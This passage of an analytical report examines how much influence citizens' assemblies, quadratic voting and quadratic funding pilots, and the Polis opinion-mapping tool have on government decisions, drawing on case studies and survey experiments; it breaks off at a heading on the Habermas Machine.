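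The council adopted all 20 measures, but officials had helped choose them. The negotiation may have saved good ideas that a minister would otherwise have rejected as impractical, but it also moved the refusals to an earlier and less public stage. Readers can look up why Belgian politicians turned down ten recommendations, but to find out what officials in Paris did not want, they would have to compare the 43 with the final 20.

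Adoption did not guarantee that the measures would be fully carried out either. Ville de Paris' *Livret de suivi des mesures citoyennes* (2025) reviews them a year later, and some of the city's replies fall well short of what the measures called for.

| What the resolution asked for | What the city reported in July 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| A plan for at least 3,000 new shelter places | Several new sites, with figures for two that would house about 130 people |
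| A study following young people from age 17 to 25 after they leave care | A short in-house study of people who had recently left |
| A committee in every district to follow the cases of homeless people | Committees in every district since September 2024, which met 65 times that year |
| Continued heavy investment in public housing | An existing target of 40% public housing by 2035 |

In the last row, the assembly again asked for what the authority already intended to do. The district committees are more promising. The city says they drew up plans for over 200 situations and that it created 15 jobs to support the work. But the committees started only two months after the vote, so officials may have been preparing them before it.

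The same group of members also submitted a motion, on a topic they had chosen themselves, for 100 "garden streets" with at least half of their surface permeable. The city had greened more than 300 streets and squares since 2020 and would clearly have continued without the motion. But it reports that it reworked several projects after the motion to make them greener, and it names seven that now qualify as garden streets. If the city's own account is accurate, the assembly changed how the city carried out a policy it already had.

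### The Commission's panel on democratic resilience

The newest of these bodies can demand the least from the authority that convened it. The European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience brought together about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries over three weekends in autumn 2026. On 22 November they gave 23 recommendations to Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the European Commission. The recommendations covered subjects including AI, safe social media platforms, political transparency and citizenship education, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*.

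The EU treaties oblige the Commission to consult widely, but no law requires it to adopt a panel's recommendations, put them to a vote or explain why it rejects any of them. The Commission says its panels are meant to "inform policy making". By contrast, if a European Citizens' Initiative collects a million valid signatures, the Commission must state publicly what action it will take, if any, and why.

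The timing also limits what the panel can change, because the Commission had already adopted the plan it follows, the European Democracy Shield. The 20 recommendations from an earlier panel in 2026, on preparing for emergencies, would also feed into an existing strategy (The Brussels Times' *EU citizens' panel calls for door-to-door crisis guidance, inclusivity reforms*). Panels that meet at this stage may affect how the Commission carries out a plan but come too late to affect whether it has one. Democracy International (2026), a campaign group, proposes a panel on democratic resilience every two years, whose recommendations would feed directly into the priorities of a new EU centre on the subject. That would involve citizens earlier, but the group calls these mechanisms advisory too.

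### Legal design or political cover

Legal design alone does not explain why some assemblies change the law. British Columbia's assembly had the strongest legal protection, but it achieved much less than Ireland's abortion assembly, whose report the government was free to ignore. British Columbia's rules ensured that the members' proposal reached voters intact, unlike those of the Irish assembly on gender equality and the French convention, but the proposal fell short of the 60% of votes it needed.

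The rival explanation is that an assembly succeeds when a governing party already wants to make a hard decision and needs political cover. In one documented case, the Brussels minister used a citizens' panel to win over reluctant parties. Ireland's abortion vote fits fairly well, because politicians faced growing demands to act on a subject many had long avoided. In Paris, the executive asked for advice on homelessness and then helped write it. Macron needed a climate policy that would not restart the protests, and his government favoured the measures least likely to do so.

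This explanation is hard to disprove, however, because one can say of any recommendation that became law that the government already wanted it, and most of these cases have no record of the government's earlier intentions. The French recommendations that were new to political debate are the best evidence against it. A government cannot have been waiting for cover to adopt an idea that nobody was discussing. It may have liked the idea once it heard it, but in that case the members had influence.

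The first two Belgian assemblies come closest to separating the explanations, because the Citizens' Council chose their topics independently of parliament's agenda, so politicians could not pick subjects on which they wanted support. Politicians still had to respond, and they supported about a third of the recommendations more or less as written, including several that matched their own reforms. Without strong political will, a duty to respond seems to produce modest influence. This is a judgement based on few cases, but political will appears to matter more than legal design for whether a recommendation becomes law, while design matters more for whether it is still in the members' own words when it reaches a decision.

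### Should an assembly bind elected politicians?

Legal design could go beyond protecting proposals from rewriting and make assemblies' recommendations binding. The main objection is that nobody elected the members. Voters could not remove them for a bad law, as they can a politician, because members are chosen by lot and go home when the assembly closes. The members are also not a perfect sample. For its first assembly, Paris invited 10,000 voters and filled the 100 seats from those who were interested.

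In France this objection was partly constitutional. A president can send a proposal to parliament unchanged but cannot oblige parliament to pass it, and its members have their own mandate from voters. Some critics called the convention illegitimate, according to Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law. Courant (2021), in *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate*, presents the convention as a warning about a state that makes a promise it cannot keep.

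One reply is to let voters decide in a referendum. The assembly then binds nobody, and its proposal becomes law only if a majority of the whole electorate wants it. This answers the objection well for a single, clear question such as a new voting system, but it would be impractical for 149 climate measures. A referendum also protects the members' work only if the ballot carries their text, as it did in British Columbia but not in Ireland in 2024. Politicians are still interested in the idea. In February 2026 a committee of the French National Assembly examined a constitutional bill for a "deliberative" referendum that citizens could initiate (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 34* (2026)).

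The other reply is to impose a duty to respond, which leaves elected politicians accountable for the decision but makes them give reasons that voters can judge. José Grommes, a member of the German-speaking Community's parliament, has defended its system on these grounds. He argues that not every recommendation can be carried out exactly and that politicians should say openly where they have had to compromise. A duty to respond avoids the problem of unelected lawmakers, but a government determined to refuse can do so with few consequences, particularly if nobody reads its reasons.

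Someone therefore has to keep asking what has happened to an assembly's proposals, as the Belgian Citizens' Council does for a year after each assembly. Giraudet (2022), who led a team that observed the French convention, recommends stronger rules on how governments follow up such proposals. If Macron had promised a reasoned public answer to each of the 149 measures instead of promising to pass them on without filter, he could have kept his word and still refused some of them. His government would then have had to explain why it responded to a proposal about packaging with money for organic waste bins.

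## Survey experiments on acceptance without influence

When a government ignores a citizens' assembly, nobody can observe how the same public would have felt without one. Researchers therefore use vignette experiments, in which each respondent reads a short account of a political decision. They randomly vary whether citizens took part, whether the authority followed their advice and whether the respondent likes the result. They then ask how fair the process was and how willing the respondent is to accept the decision. Because respondents receive their version at random, a large difference in the average answers must come from what they read.

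### An overruled assembly in Ireland

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, surveyed 1,309 Irish adults in the winter of 2020–21 about a basic income of €200 a week, which would raise taxes and replace most other welfare benefits. Respondents first said whether they wanted the policy. A third then read that no citizens' assembly had been involved, a third that an assembly had recommended what they wanted, and a third that it had recommended the opposite. Half read that parliament made the final decision, and half that voters did in a referendum. The study only described decisions that went against the respondent, because people who get what they want tend to accept it however it came about.

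| What respondents read | Effect on perceived fairness (0–10) | Effect on acceptance (0–10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An assembly whose advice prevailed, compared with no assembly | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly whose advice was overruled, compared with no assembly | +0.45 | +0.14 (could be chance) |
| A referendum, compared with a vote in parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

Holding an assembly and then overruling it made the process look slightly fairer but did not clearly make people more willing to accept the result. When parliament overruled the assembly, even the gain in perceived fairness (0.31) could be due to chance. Overruling the assembly did not cause a backlash, however. A referendum increased acceptance more than an assembly whose advice was followed, which fits the satisfaction that Indonesian villagers got from voting.

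The first two rows are harder to compare than they look because the final decision went against every respondent. The assembly had therefore disagreed with respondents when its advice was followed and agreed with them when parliament or the voters overruled it. Some of the extra acceptance in the first row may come from learning that two bodies had reached the same conclusion. The assembly does not seem to have simply changed people's minds about basic income, since respondents were equally likely to switch sides whichever version they read.

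The gains came from people with little trust in politicians. Among those who trusted politicians more, an assembly made no difference even when its advice prevailed. *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in South Korea. The study asked 2,083 adults about a larger budget for a public park and a merger of local schools, and varied whether the local government had held a citizen forum. The forum raised the perceived legitimacy of the process among both supporters and opponents of the policy, but it had little effect on people who were not hostile to elites. The people an authority most needs to win over thus seem to be the most responsive, and in Ireland they were also the ones who cared whether the advice prevailed.

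### A backlash in Flanders

In *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) found that ignoring advice can be worse than never asking for it. In the summer of 2020, 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, read mock newspaper articles about how the regional government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. In three of the five versions, the government asked a panel of 50 randomly chosen citizens, who recommended two measures. Depending on the version, it then adopted both, one of them plus one of its own, or two entirely different ones. In the other two versions, the government decided without a panel, either after internal discussion or after consulting experts and interest groups.

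These are the effects compared with a decision the government made after internal discussion, on seven-point scales:

| Measure | Government adopted both recommendations | Government adopted neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Acceptance of the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| General trust in the government | No clear effect | −0.24 |

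The backlash occurred even though the articles stated that the panel's advice was not legally binding. Adopting only one of the two recommendations also seemed to lower support, by 0.15 to 0.32 points depending on the measure. That result is exploratory, but partial adoption is common. In OECD figures that Van Dijk and Lefevere cite, about half of 55 panels and assemblies had only some of their recommendations carried out, and one in ten had none.

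Germann and colleagues see the two studies as agreeing, because in both most of the benefit depends on the authority following the advice. But the results differ on whether an authority that ignores advice ends up worse off than one that never asked. In Flanders, an ignored panel lowered perceived fairness by about 11% of the scale's length, while in Ireland an overruled assembly raised it by about 4.5%. That gap is too large to attribute to chance with samples of this size.

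The comparison groups may explain part of the difference. All the Irish respondents first read a description of citizens' assemblies and were told that the decision could go to one. The comparison group then learned that no assembly had been involved, which some may have taken as a refusal to ask. The Flemish comparison group read nothing about panels. If this is the reason, ignoring advice does less additional harm to an authority where people already expect to be consulted, because failing to consult them is also harmful. The studies also differed in topic, and the Flemish sample had too many older, educated and politically interested men, so this is only a guess.

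A money game that Van Dijk and Lefevere describe supports the Flemish result. One player divided $20, kept $17 and gave the respondent $3. Respondents who could speak before the decision judged the other player less fair, and were less satisfied, than those who could not.

### Whether people care more about the process or the result

*Process vs. Outcome?* (Werner and Marien, 2020) brought together twelve experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 participants in total. In all twelve, people judged a participatory process fairer than a decision by representatives, even when they disliked the result.

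In the three Dutch experiments, respondents watched a cartoon about a local dispute, such as whether to open a reception centre for 150 Syrian refugees. Either the municipal leaders decided, or 40 residents chosen by lot did and the municipality carried out what most of them wanted. The Swedish experiments mostly compared referendums with decisions by politicians or experts. In two of them, high school classes received real money, about $290 on average, and had to choose between spending it on a party and donating it to Doctors Without Borders. None of the twelve experiments included an authority that asked for advice and then ignored it.

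The appendix to *Process vs. Outcome?* gives the effects on perceived fairness on a scale from 0 to 1. Participation raised perceived fairness by between 0.07 and 0.27, with a simple average of 0.17. Getting one's preferred result raised it by between 0.04 and 0.38, with a simple average of 0.21, and had the larger effect in eight of the twelve experiments. The Dutch figures for participation may be a little high because the comparison group watched a municipality turn down a proposal for a citizens' forum.

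Nine of the twelve experiments came from the Swedish political scientist Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, who had concluded that legitimacy depends mainly on a favourable result, according to Kim and colleagues. Werner and Marien reached a more hopeful conclusion from partly the same data, because they asked whether participation improves on ordinary representative decisions, not whether it makes losers as content as winners. The two conclusions are compatible. But it is easier to raise perceived fairness than acceptance. In Ireland, assemblies and referendums had smaller effects on acceptance than on perceived fairness.

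Acceptance of a real assembly's proposals was also more closely tied to people's views of the proposals than to their views of the process. In 2022 Luxembourg's government asked 100 randomly selected people for advice on climate policy, and they made 56 recommendations. Paulis, Pilet and colleagues (2025), in *When climate assemblies call for stringent climate mitigation policies*, then asked 1,777 residents about five of the more demanding ones, including higher carbon taxes. Agreement with a measure best predicted whether people would accept it. Those who disagreed were more willing to accept it if they considered climate assemblies fair. The survey did not use random assignment, so general trust in government could explain both why people considered assemblies fair and why they accepted the measures.

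In Flanders, how people reacted when the government ignored the panel depended partly on what it did instead. People who strongly favoured the measures it chose still thought the process less fair, but they were not clearly less willing to accept the decision. A government can therefore probably overrule its advisers without losing much public acceptance if its own choice is popular. The public is more likely to punish it for rejecting advice in favour of a measure people dislike, which would be unpopular even without the panel's advice.

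### What an authority gains by following or ignoring advice

The Flemish figures allow a rough calculation of how much leverage an advisory process has. Let n be the share of the public who know that a panel took place, and r the share of those people who also know what the government did with its advice. For people who know both, following the advice instead of ignoring it raises acceptance by 0.45 + 0.53, or 0.98 points. Averaged over the whole public:

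reward for following the advice = n × r × 0.98

If half the public has heard of the panel and half of those people learn how it ended, the reward is about 0.25 points on the seven-point scale. If only a tenth of those who have heard of the panel learn how it ended, the reward is 0.05 points, which is unlikely to sway a minister who dislikes the advice.

A government that has no intention of following advice must decide whether to ask for it at all. Let h be the gain in acceptance among people who hear that a panel took place but never learn what became of its advice. Then:

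effect of asking and then ignoring = n × [(1 − r) × h − r × 0.53]

The experiments do not measure h on this scale. If people who hear no more assume that the government followed the advice, h is 0.45, and the government gains from a panel it ignores as long as r is below 0.46. If h is only 0.2, the threshold is 0.27. The number of people who have heard of the panel affects the size of the gain or loss, but whether it is a gain or a loss depends on how many of them find out what happened next.

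In practice r is probably low. The Irish respondents answered questions about the account soon after reading it, yet 34% of those who had read about an assembly could not correctly say what it had recommended. Among all respondents, 40% could not recall the final decision. Ireland has held some of the world's best-known assemblies, but only a little over 60% of the sample had heard of the one that discussed abortion. A survey cited in *Climate change assemblies as spaces for the potential mitigation of climate policy* (Suiter, Saude and McNally, 2025) found that more than 40% of Germans had never heard of citizens' assemblies.

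The general public therefore puts little pressure on an authority to follow the advice of a typical advisory process. The pressure is greater when a leader makes a conspicuous promise, as Macron did, or when the opposition and the press keep reporting on what happened to the recommendations. A duty to respond could also help, but only if somebody publicises the refusals. Survey averages may understate the pressure, since the few people who notice may include journalists and organised groups whose opinion a minister cares about.

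An authority that quietly ignores advice still runs some risk of exposure, so it is safer to ask for advice it expects to like. The Flemish respondents read that the government had adopted both recommendations, but did not learn whether it had already planned those measures. A government that had planned them would presumably gain the same 0.45 points of acceptance as one that had changed its mind, even though the panel had no influence. Authorities can make such a match more likely by controlling the panel's agenda. The Brussels mobility panel was close to this case, since most of its ideas already fitted what the minister wanted.

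Running a good process may also bring little reward. A Finnish experiment, *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, used a real 2021 citizens' jury on climate policy. Reading the jury's recommendations and the reasons for them increased people's trust in it, but information about its composition and competence had no effect. People do care about power when researchers ask them directly. In *Shifting the power balance?*, a study of local government, participants most clearly preferred decisions that citizens and government make together. Yet the instrument they most widely favoured was the consultation, which usually leaves the decision with the government.

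### What hypothetical decisions leave out

The decision in a vignette experiment does not raise respondents' taxes or remove a car lane they use. Saying they would accept it is easier than complying with it or voting again for the party responsible. Respondents also read a short, neutral description of the assembly, whereas a real assembly has opponents who call it a waste of money or a front for the government.

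The public may be less impressed by real assemblies. In *Do Voters Trust Deliberative Minipublics?*, Már and Gastil (2021) studied citizen panels that review ballot measures for voters in three US states, and found that respondents were, on average, unsure about the panels or leaned towards distrust. Even fictitious assemblies do not always have much effect. In a survey of 5,556 people in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland, Suiter and colleagues tested whether describing one would correct mistaken beliefs about climate policy. For most people it made little difference.

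Each experiment also covers only one episode. If a government ignored one panel after another, people might become angrier each time, or they might stop expecting anything and no longer be disappointed. The Irish and Flemish studies did not test what happens when an authority weakens a recommendation before carrying it out, as France often did, or never replies. They also did not test whether a good explanation makes a refusal easier to accept, which matters a great deal for how much a duty to respond can achieve.

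The largest gap in these studies is that they measure how the public reacts, but not whether politicians expect and fear that reaction. An advisory process gains leverage from public reaction only if they do. A minister who believes that nobody is paying attention will feel free to ignore a panel, even if the backlash would be severe. Testing this would require an experiment on officials. For example, researchers could show the Flemish results to a random half of the councils about to reply to a citizens' panel, then compare the two groups' replies.

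## Pilots of quadratic voting and quadratic funding

An ordinary ballot gives the same weight to a voter who barely prefers one option and a voter whose home depends on the other. Quadratic voting lets people show how much they care by buying extra votes, each at a higher price than the last. If it works, officials get a more accurate picture of what people want, but in most pilots so far they were free to ignore it.

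### Why the price is quadratic

If n votes on an item take n² credits, one more vote takes another 2n + 1. A voter keeps adding votes until the next one would take more credits than it is worth to her. If she has 100 credits and values each additional vote on one item at 20 credits, she stops at 10 votes, because the tenth took 19 credits and an eleventh would take 21. A voter who values each additional vote on four items at 10 credits stops at 5 votes on each. Both have spent 100 credits, but the first has cast 10 votes and the second 20.

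The number of votes is thus proportional to how much the voter cares, and no other pricing rule has this effect. *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) shows why by supposing that v votes cost v^a credits. A voter with a stake of u in the result then buys votes in proportion to u^(1/(a − 1)), which is proportional to u only when a = 2. If a is close to 1, a voter who cares slightly more buys vastly more votes, and the person who cares most decides everything. If a is very large, everyone buys one vote, as in an ordinary election.

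The claim that this leads to the best decision depends on several assumptions. Voters must act alone and in their own interest, and must agree on the chance that one more vote will change the result. Society must have distributed the credits fairly. There must also be many decisions, each small enough that a voter has good reason to save credits for later ones. "Best" here means the largest total benefit measured in credits, so the best decision can still violate somebody's rights.

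*Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) gives a more rigorous version that does not assume voters agree on the chance of changing the result. Voters choose between two options, knowing their own stakes but not anyone else's. The stakes are drawn independently from a distribution that everyone knows. Lalley and Weyl prove that the expected loss from bad decisions shrinks towards zero as the number of voters grows. The main exception to proportional voting is an occasional extremist on the losing side who buys enough votes to overturn the result alone. The chance that the electorate contains such a person is roughly inversely proportional to its size. Even so, Lalley and Weyl advise against high-stakes political uses without more small experiments.

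The pilots mostly gave people equal budgets of credits that they could spend only on a single poll. The votes can therefore show that a tenant cares more about housing than about parks, but not that she cares more about housing than a well-off neighbour cares about any issue.

### Quadratic funding and the capped pool

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, apply the same idea to donations. People give their own money to projects, and a sponsor tops up each project until it has:

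total funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √c_N)²

where c₁ to c_N are the individual gifts. The top-up is meant to correct free-riding. Someone who gives a dollar to a park bears the full cost but gets only a small part of the benefit, so people give too little, especially to things that benefit many people. Under the formula, a donor gives until her own benefit from another dollar of funding equals √c divided by the sum of all the square roots. These fractions add up to 1 across the donors. Together they therefore gain exactly one dollar from the last dollar spent, which is where spending should stop.

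The result again assumes that donors act independently. It also assumes that they ignore any tax they pay towards the top-up, that wealth is fairly distributed to begin with, and that nobody can pose as several people.

Few sponsors can afford the full formula. With a limited pool, Buterin and colleagues scale it down:

total funding = α × (√c₁ + … + √c_N)² + (1 − α) × (c₁ + … + c_N)

and choose α, a number between 0 and 1, so that the top-ups fit the pool.

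| Gifts | Donors pay | Full formula | With α = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 gifts of $1 | $100 | $10,000 | $1,090 |
| One gift of $100 | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The hundred small donors still do much better than the single large one, but their project now gets a top-up of $990 instead of $9,900. A cap also makes projects compete for the same money. If the pool contains $990 and a second project also attracts a hundred gifts of $1, α falls to 0.05 and each project gets a top-up of $495. Donors no longer determine total spending on public goods, only how to divide a sum the sponsor has fixed.

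### Colorado's ranking of spending bills

The best-documented pilot of quadratic voting involved politicians rather than the public. Colorado's legislature sets aside a small part of the budget for new bills each year. In 2019 it had $40 million out of about $30.5 billion for this purpose, while more than 100 bills seeking funding would have cost over $120 million, according to The Colorado Sun (2019). Party leaders had usually decided which bills to fund. In 2018 Chris Hansen, a Democratic representative, gave each House Democrat 15 votes to cast for 15 bills, but this produced what he called a "big blob" of bills with similar support. The following year the House Democrats used quadratic voting, and a bill on equal pay for women ranked first.

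The ranking was advisory. Leaders combined it with a list from the Senate Democrats, who had used an ordinary ranked ballot, and then funded more than 40 bills. They considered some low-ranked bills too important to ignore, including an overhaul of sales tax collection. Proposals for referendums on sports betting and taxpayer refunds also got few votes. Hansen thought his colleagues had sensibly saved their credits because those bills would go ahead anyway. But saving credits for this reason breaks the assumption that voters see every vote as equally likely to matter, and a low rank can then indicate either indifference to a bill or confidence that it will go ahead. Hansen also said that the House would "undoubtedly" have funded many of the bills whatever procedure it had used.

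The poll became routine, and Senate Republicans tried it too in 2022. RadicalxChange, a non-profit that Weyl helped to found, supplied the software. Its own history, *Quadratic Voting in Colorado*, describes the 2021 results as anonymous and non-binding. In 2023 the Democrats had 99 credits each and ranked 140 bills. *Transparency concerns linger after Colorado Democrats release secret survey results* (2023), from the public radio station KUNC, quotes Hansen as saying that the results "highly correlate" with which bills pass. KUNC reporter Scott Franz checked this in *Secret survey might explain lack of fire camera bill* and found that expensive bills near the bottom of the list lost their funding, failed or died without a public vote more often than those near the top. There were exceptions, such as a bill for "In God We Trust" licence plates, which was at the bottom of the list but passed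 in 2023.

Leaders tended to favour the higher-ranked bills, but the ranking may not have persuaded them. The people who ranked the bills also voted on them, so a bill that most Democrats wanted would probably have ranked high and passed even without the poll. Dahl's chameleon senator, who votes for whichever side he expects to win, looks powerful for a similar reason.

Two wildfire bills show how hard it is to tell whether a low rank in the poll kills a bill. In 2022 the Senate unanimously passed Senator Kerry Donovan's bill to spend $3 million a year on fire investigators, but the House never gave it a hearing. In KUNC's *A secret ballot system at Colorado’s statehouse is quietly killing bills* (2022), Donovan blamed its low score in the poll. In 2023 Senate Democrats ranked a $2 million bill for fire-detection cameras second of 25 on one list, while House Democrats ranked it fifteenth.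 It passed the Senate unanimously and then died in a House committee. The low rank may have killed it, or House Democrats may not have cared much about cameras, which would explain both the rank and the outcome. Similar camera bills had failed before.

If the poll had any influence of its own, it was most plausibly through timing. Hansen told Franz that higher-ranked bills tend to get votes earlier in the session, when they have a better chance. This could decide the outcome for a bill that leaders had no strong opinion about, but would make little difference to one they had already decided to fund. Any influence went to ordinary members at the expense of leaders, and the public gained none directly. Donovan said lobbyists knew when the poll took place and emailed members to ask for support.

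In January 2024 a judge stopped the anonymous version, ruling in Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024) that it was a secret ballot, which the state's open meetings law forbids, even if the results were "not outcome determinative". The order allows transparent quadratic voting, but the Democrats switched to a Google form on which named members picked a limited number of bills. The Senate president, Steve Fenberg, called the new results "simply a data point", according to KUNC's *Colorado Democrats eliminate secrecy from bill ranking survey and reveal spending priorities* (2024).

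### Taiwan, Gitcoin and two American cities

Taiwan opened quadratic voting to the public through its Presidential Hackathon, a yearly government contest for teams with ideas for solving public problems. *“Quadratic Voting” and “Common Ownership Self-Assessed Tax”* (Tang and Peng, 2019) reports that the contest adopted the method in 2019. According to the Hackathon's instructions to voters, *民眾平方投票說明* (2021), citizens who had verified their identity online each got 99 points and had five days to use them. A voter can cast at most 9 votes for one proposal, which takes 81 points and leaves 18, so anyone who wants to use all their points has to look at a second proposal.

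The public and a group of judges both help choose the winners. *When We Wish Together We Accomplish Together*, by the government's digital innovation office, PDIS, reports that a point or two, or even a fraction of a point, often decides which teams reach the last 20 and the last 10. Five teams a year then receive a trophy from the president. Audrey Tang, who introduced the voting system, said that the government had delivered all five of the previous year's winning projects. Those teams won in 2018, before the public had quadratic votes, so this record is evidence of the government's commitment and not of the voting rule's effect.

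Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, comes closest to a binding process. Companies and foundations donate a pool, and the quadratic formula, not a committee, determines how to divide it. *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025) puts the usual pool at $50,000 to $200,000, for a fixed list of projects vetted by hand. Small donors therefore have real influence over how the money is divided, but none over the size of the pool, and the organisers decide which projects are eligible.

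In 2023, New York council member Kristin Richardson Jordan used quadratic voting to poll residents of her Harlem district on a $1 million capital budget. The result was advisory. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in New York City* reports that 80% of voters were satisfied with the process. It also lists the votes for each of the twelve projects, but not which ones Jordan later funded.

The most popular project, an affordable housing scheme with 136 votes, would have cost the entire $1 million. For $775,000, Jordan could instead have funded five other projects with a combined 415 votes: two improvements to one school, new technology for another, a riverside park, and a set of small park works. Quadratic voting doesn't determine which is the better use of the money, so somebody still has to choose a rule for picking winners from the votes.

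The rule for choosing winning projects can make a large difference. *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods* (2025) evaluated a participatory budget in Aarau, Switzerland, where residents spread points across projects. The city then used the method of equal shares, which gives each voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together. This method funded more projects for the same money and represented more parts of the city, without using quadratic voting.

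Nashville's pilot also polled politicians. In 2022 the 40 members of its Metropolitan Council used quadratic voting to compare budget proposals, and American City & County's *Alternative quadratic voting system can improve budgetary decision making, capture diverse perspectives* reports that they considered 57 options in one evening. The results did not bind the chair of the finance committee, but she published them and used them to prepare her recommendations, according to RadicalxChange's *Plural Voting in Nashville*.

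### Fake identities, collusion and unequal attention

Quadratic rules especially reward people who pretend to be several people. If votes depend on how many tokens someone owns, 100 tokens in one account give 10 votes, but the same tokens split equally between four accounts give 20.

Quadratic funding can let a fraudster profit by giving to her own project under several names. In an example from Buterin and colleagues, with α at 0.1, she gives $1 under each of 20 names, and they calculate that she receives $40 for her $20. This omits the second part of their formula, which would bring her total to $58. They also conclude that fraud needs more than 1/α names, here 10, to be profitable. Under the full formula, two names are enough, since two $1 gifts return $2.20. A smaller α makes fraud less profitable but does not remove the incentive.

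The main defence is to check identities. In Harlem, the organisers compared registrants with the electoral roll and posted each one a code. About 20% were not on the roll and never got a voting link. RadicalxChange could not say how many of these were ineligible and how many had mistyped a name or had an outdated record. Electoral rolls also leave out children and non-citizens, so strict checks can exclude residents whom organisers might want to hear from. Gitcoin, which has no electoral roll, uses its Passport system to ask users to link social media accounts and pay some tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024), which warns that real people can still collude.

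Identity checks do not prevent collusion. Suppose two voters have 100 credits each and care about different projects. Acting alone, each can buy 10 votes for their own project. If both split their credits evenly between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) proves that two colluding voters can multiply their votes by √2 in this way. By the same arithmetic, a group of 100 could multiply its votes by 10. Parties and lobby groups are well placed to organise such trades.

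Colluders have a reason to cheat one another. Buterin and colleagues describe 100 people who each give $1,000 to a sham project and share the proceeds. A participant who secretly gives nothing saves $1,000 and loses only about $200 of her share, so the scheme may collapse unless the others can see who paid. Secrecy therefore helps protect against collusion, but it conflicts with accountability when the voters are politicians. The ruling in Colorado lets citizens see how their representatives ranked each bill, but it also lets a lobbyist or colleague check whether a representative kept a promise.

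Repeated rounds make cooperation easier to sustain. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) found that project owners on Gitcoin often backed one another. This could be collusion, or programmers supporting work they know and like. Buterin and colleagues recommend auditing small groups that attract large top-ups. Gitcoin has adopted a modified formula that gives less weight to support from closely connected donors. Such a formula also penalises genuine communities, because their members support the same things, as members of a cartel do. The Harlem pilot tested whether residents could pass the identity checks, but not whether an organised group could beat the voting rule.

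Unequal attention is a problem even if everyone is honest. Quadratic voting treats a missing vote as indifference, when the voter may never have heard of the proposal. In 2019 most of the bills that Colorado's House Democrats chose came from their own chamber, and The Colorado Sun suggests that they may not have known the Senate's bills well. In Harlem about 18% of voters left some credits unspent, despite a video guide and a warning before they submitted. Some may have had nothing else to support, but RadicalxChange took this as a sign that people may not have understood the system. The emails from Colorado's lobbyists suggest that a group with money for publicity can gain votes under quadratic voting, as it can under any other rule.

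### Counting votes well and acting on them

A counting rule affects which option wins, which is separate from how much influence residents have over what the authority then does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary vote picks a project worth 100 units of benefit to residents and quadratic voting picks one worth 120. If residents' influence is 0.1 under either rule, participation is worth 10 units with the ordinary vote and 12 with the quadratic one. Keeping the ordinary vote and raising influence to 0.5 would make it worth 50. Where influence is low, a city would usually gain more by committing to act on the result than by improving the counting rule.

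The two are not completely independent, because a clear result is easier to act on. Hansen could do little with the "big blob" of 2018, and Nashville's finance chair was pleased to get a meaningful order instead of "a bunch of things that got two votes each". But simpler methods can also produce a clear order. Senator Rachel Zenzinger, who ran the Colorado Senate's ranked ballot in 2019, thought it had produced a similar outcome in a "more straightforward" way. The two chambers' lists can't be used to tell which method was better, because different people voted.

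Groups of officials in Colorado's executive branch began using quadratic voting in 2020, but the effect of the results depended heavily on the governor's response. One task force considered 19 proposals and found strong support for a new state agency for behavioural health, which the governor endorsed. In other cases the governor's office did not adopt the results, and RadicalxChange reports that some participants were disappointed.

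## Tests of AI mediators, moderators and summaries

Voters in the quadratic pilots chose from a prepared list, but in most consultations people write their own comments, and an official may receive thousands. AI civic tools can map opinions from votes on short statements, draft a text that a group can agree on, or summarise the comments directly. Each method involves choices that affect what the public appears to want.

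### Mapping opinions with Polis

Polis, the best-known tool for mapping opinions, is open-source software that became prominent through its use in Taiwan in the mid-2010s. The organiser writes some opening statements of up to 140 characters. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can submit their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's.

The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Many people vote on only some statements, so Polis fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which people's votes differ most, and places each person as a point on a flat map. K-means clustering divides the points into k groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members and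 repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis considers values of k from two to five and reports one of the resulting groupings, along with the statements on which the groups agree or differ.

*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) points out that principal component analysis is not meant for yes-or-no data, and that a person can end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views. Missing votes are another weakness. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations, with a median of 332 participants. Where the list of statements kept growing, the median participant voted on only 15% of the available statements during a first visit, so averages fill most of that person's row in the vote table.

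Gelauff also recalculated the number of groups from the final votes in 112 conversations, and the result differed from Polis's in 42 of them. Polis redraws its map as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous map, so its result depends partly on the order of events. Neither number is necessarily better, but press reports and research papers often present the number of groups as a finding about the public. Polis always reports at least two groups, so a public with no real division would still seem to have two camps.

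The software also affects which statements people see. It draws them at random, with these weights:

priority = [(1 − p) × (E + 1) × a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here a and p are the shares of people who agreed and passed, adjusted so that both start at one half for a new statement. E measures how strongly the statement separates people on the map. S is the number of responses so far, so the last factor favours new statements. Agreement raises the weight but disagreement does not, so with the same E, a statement with ten agreements gets 121 times the weight of one with ten disagreements. A bug gave all statements equal weight from March 2025 to July 2026, so the same settings produced a different process then.

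### The Habermas Machine

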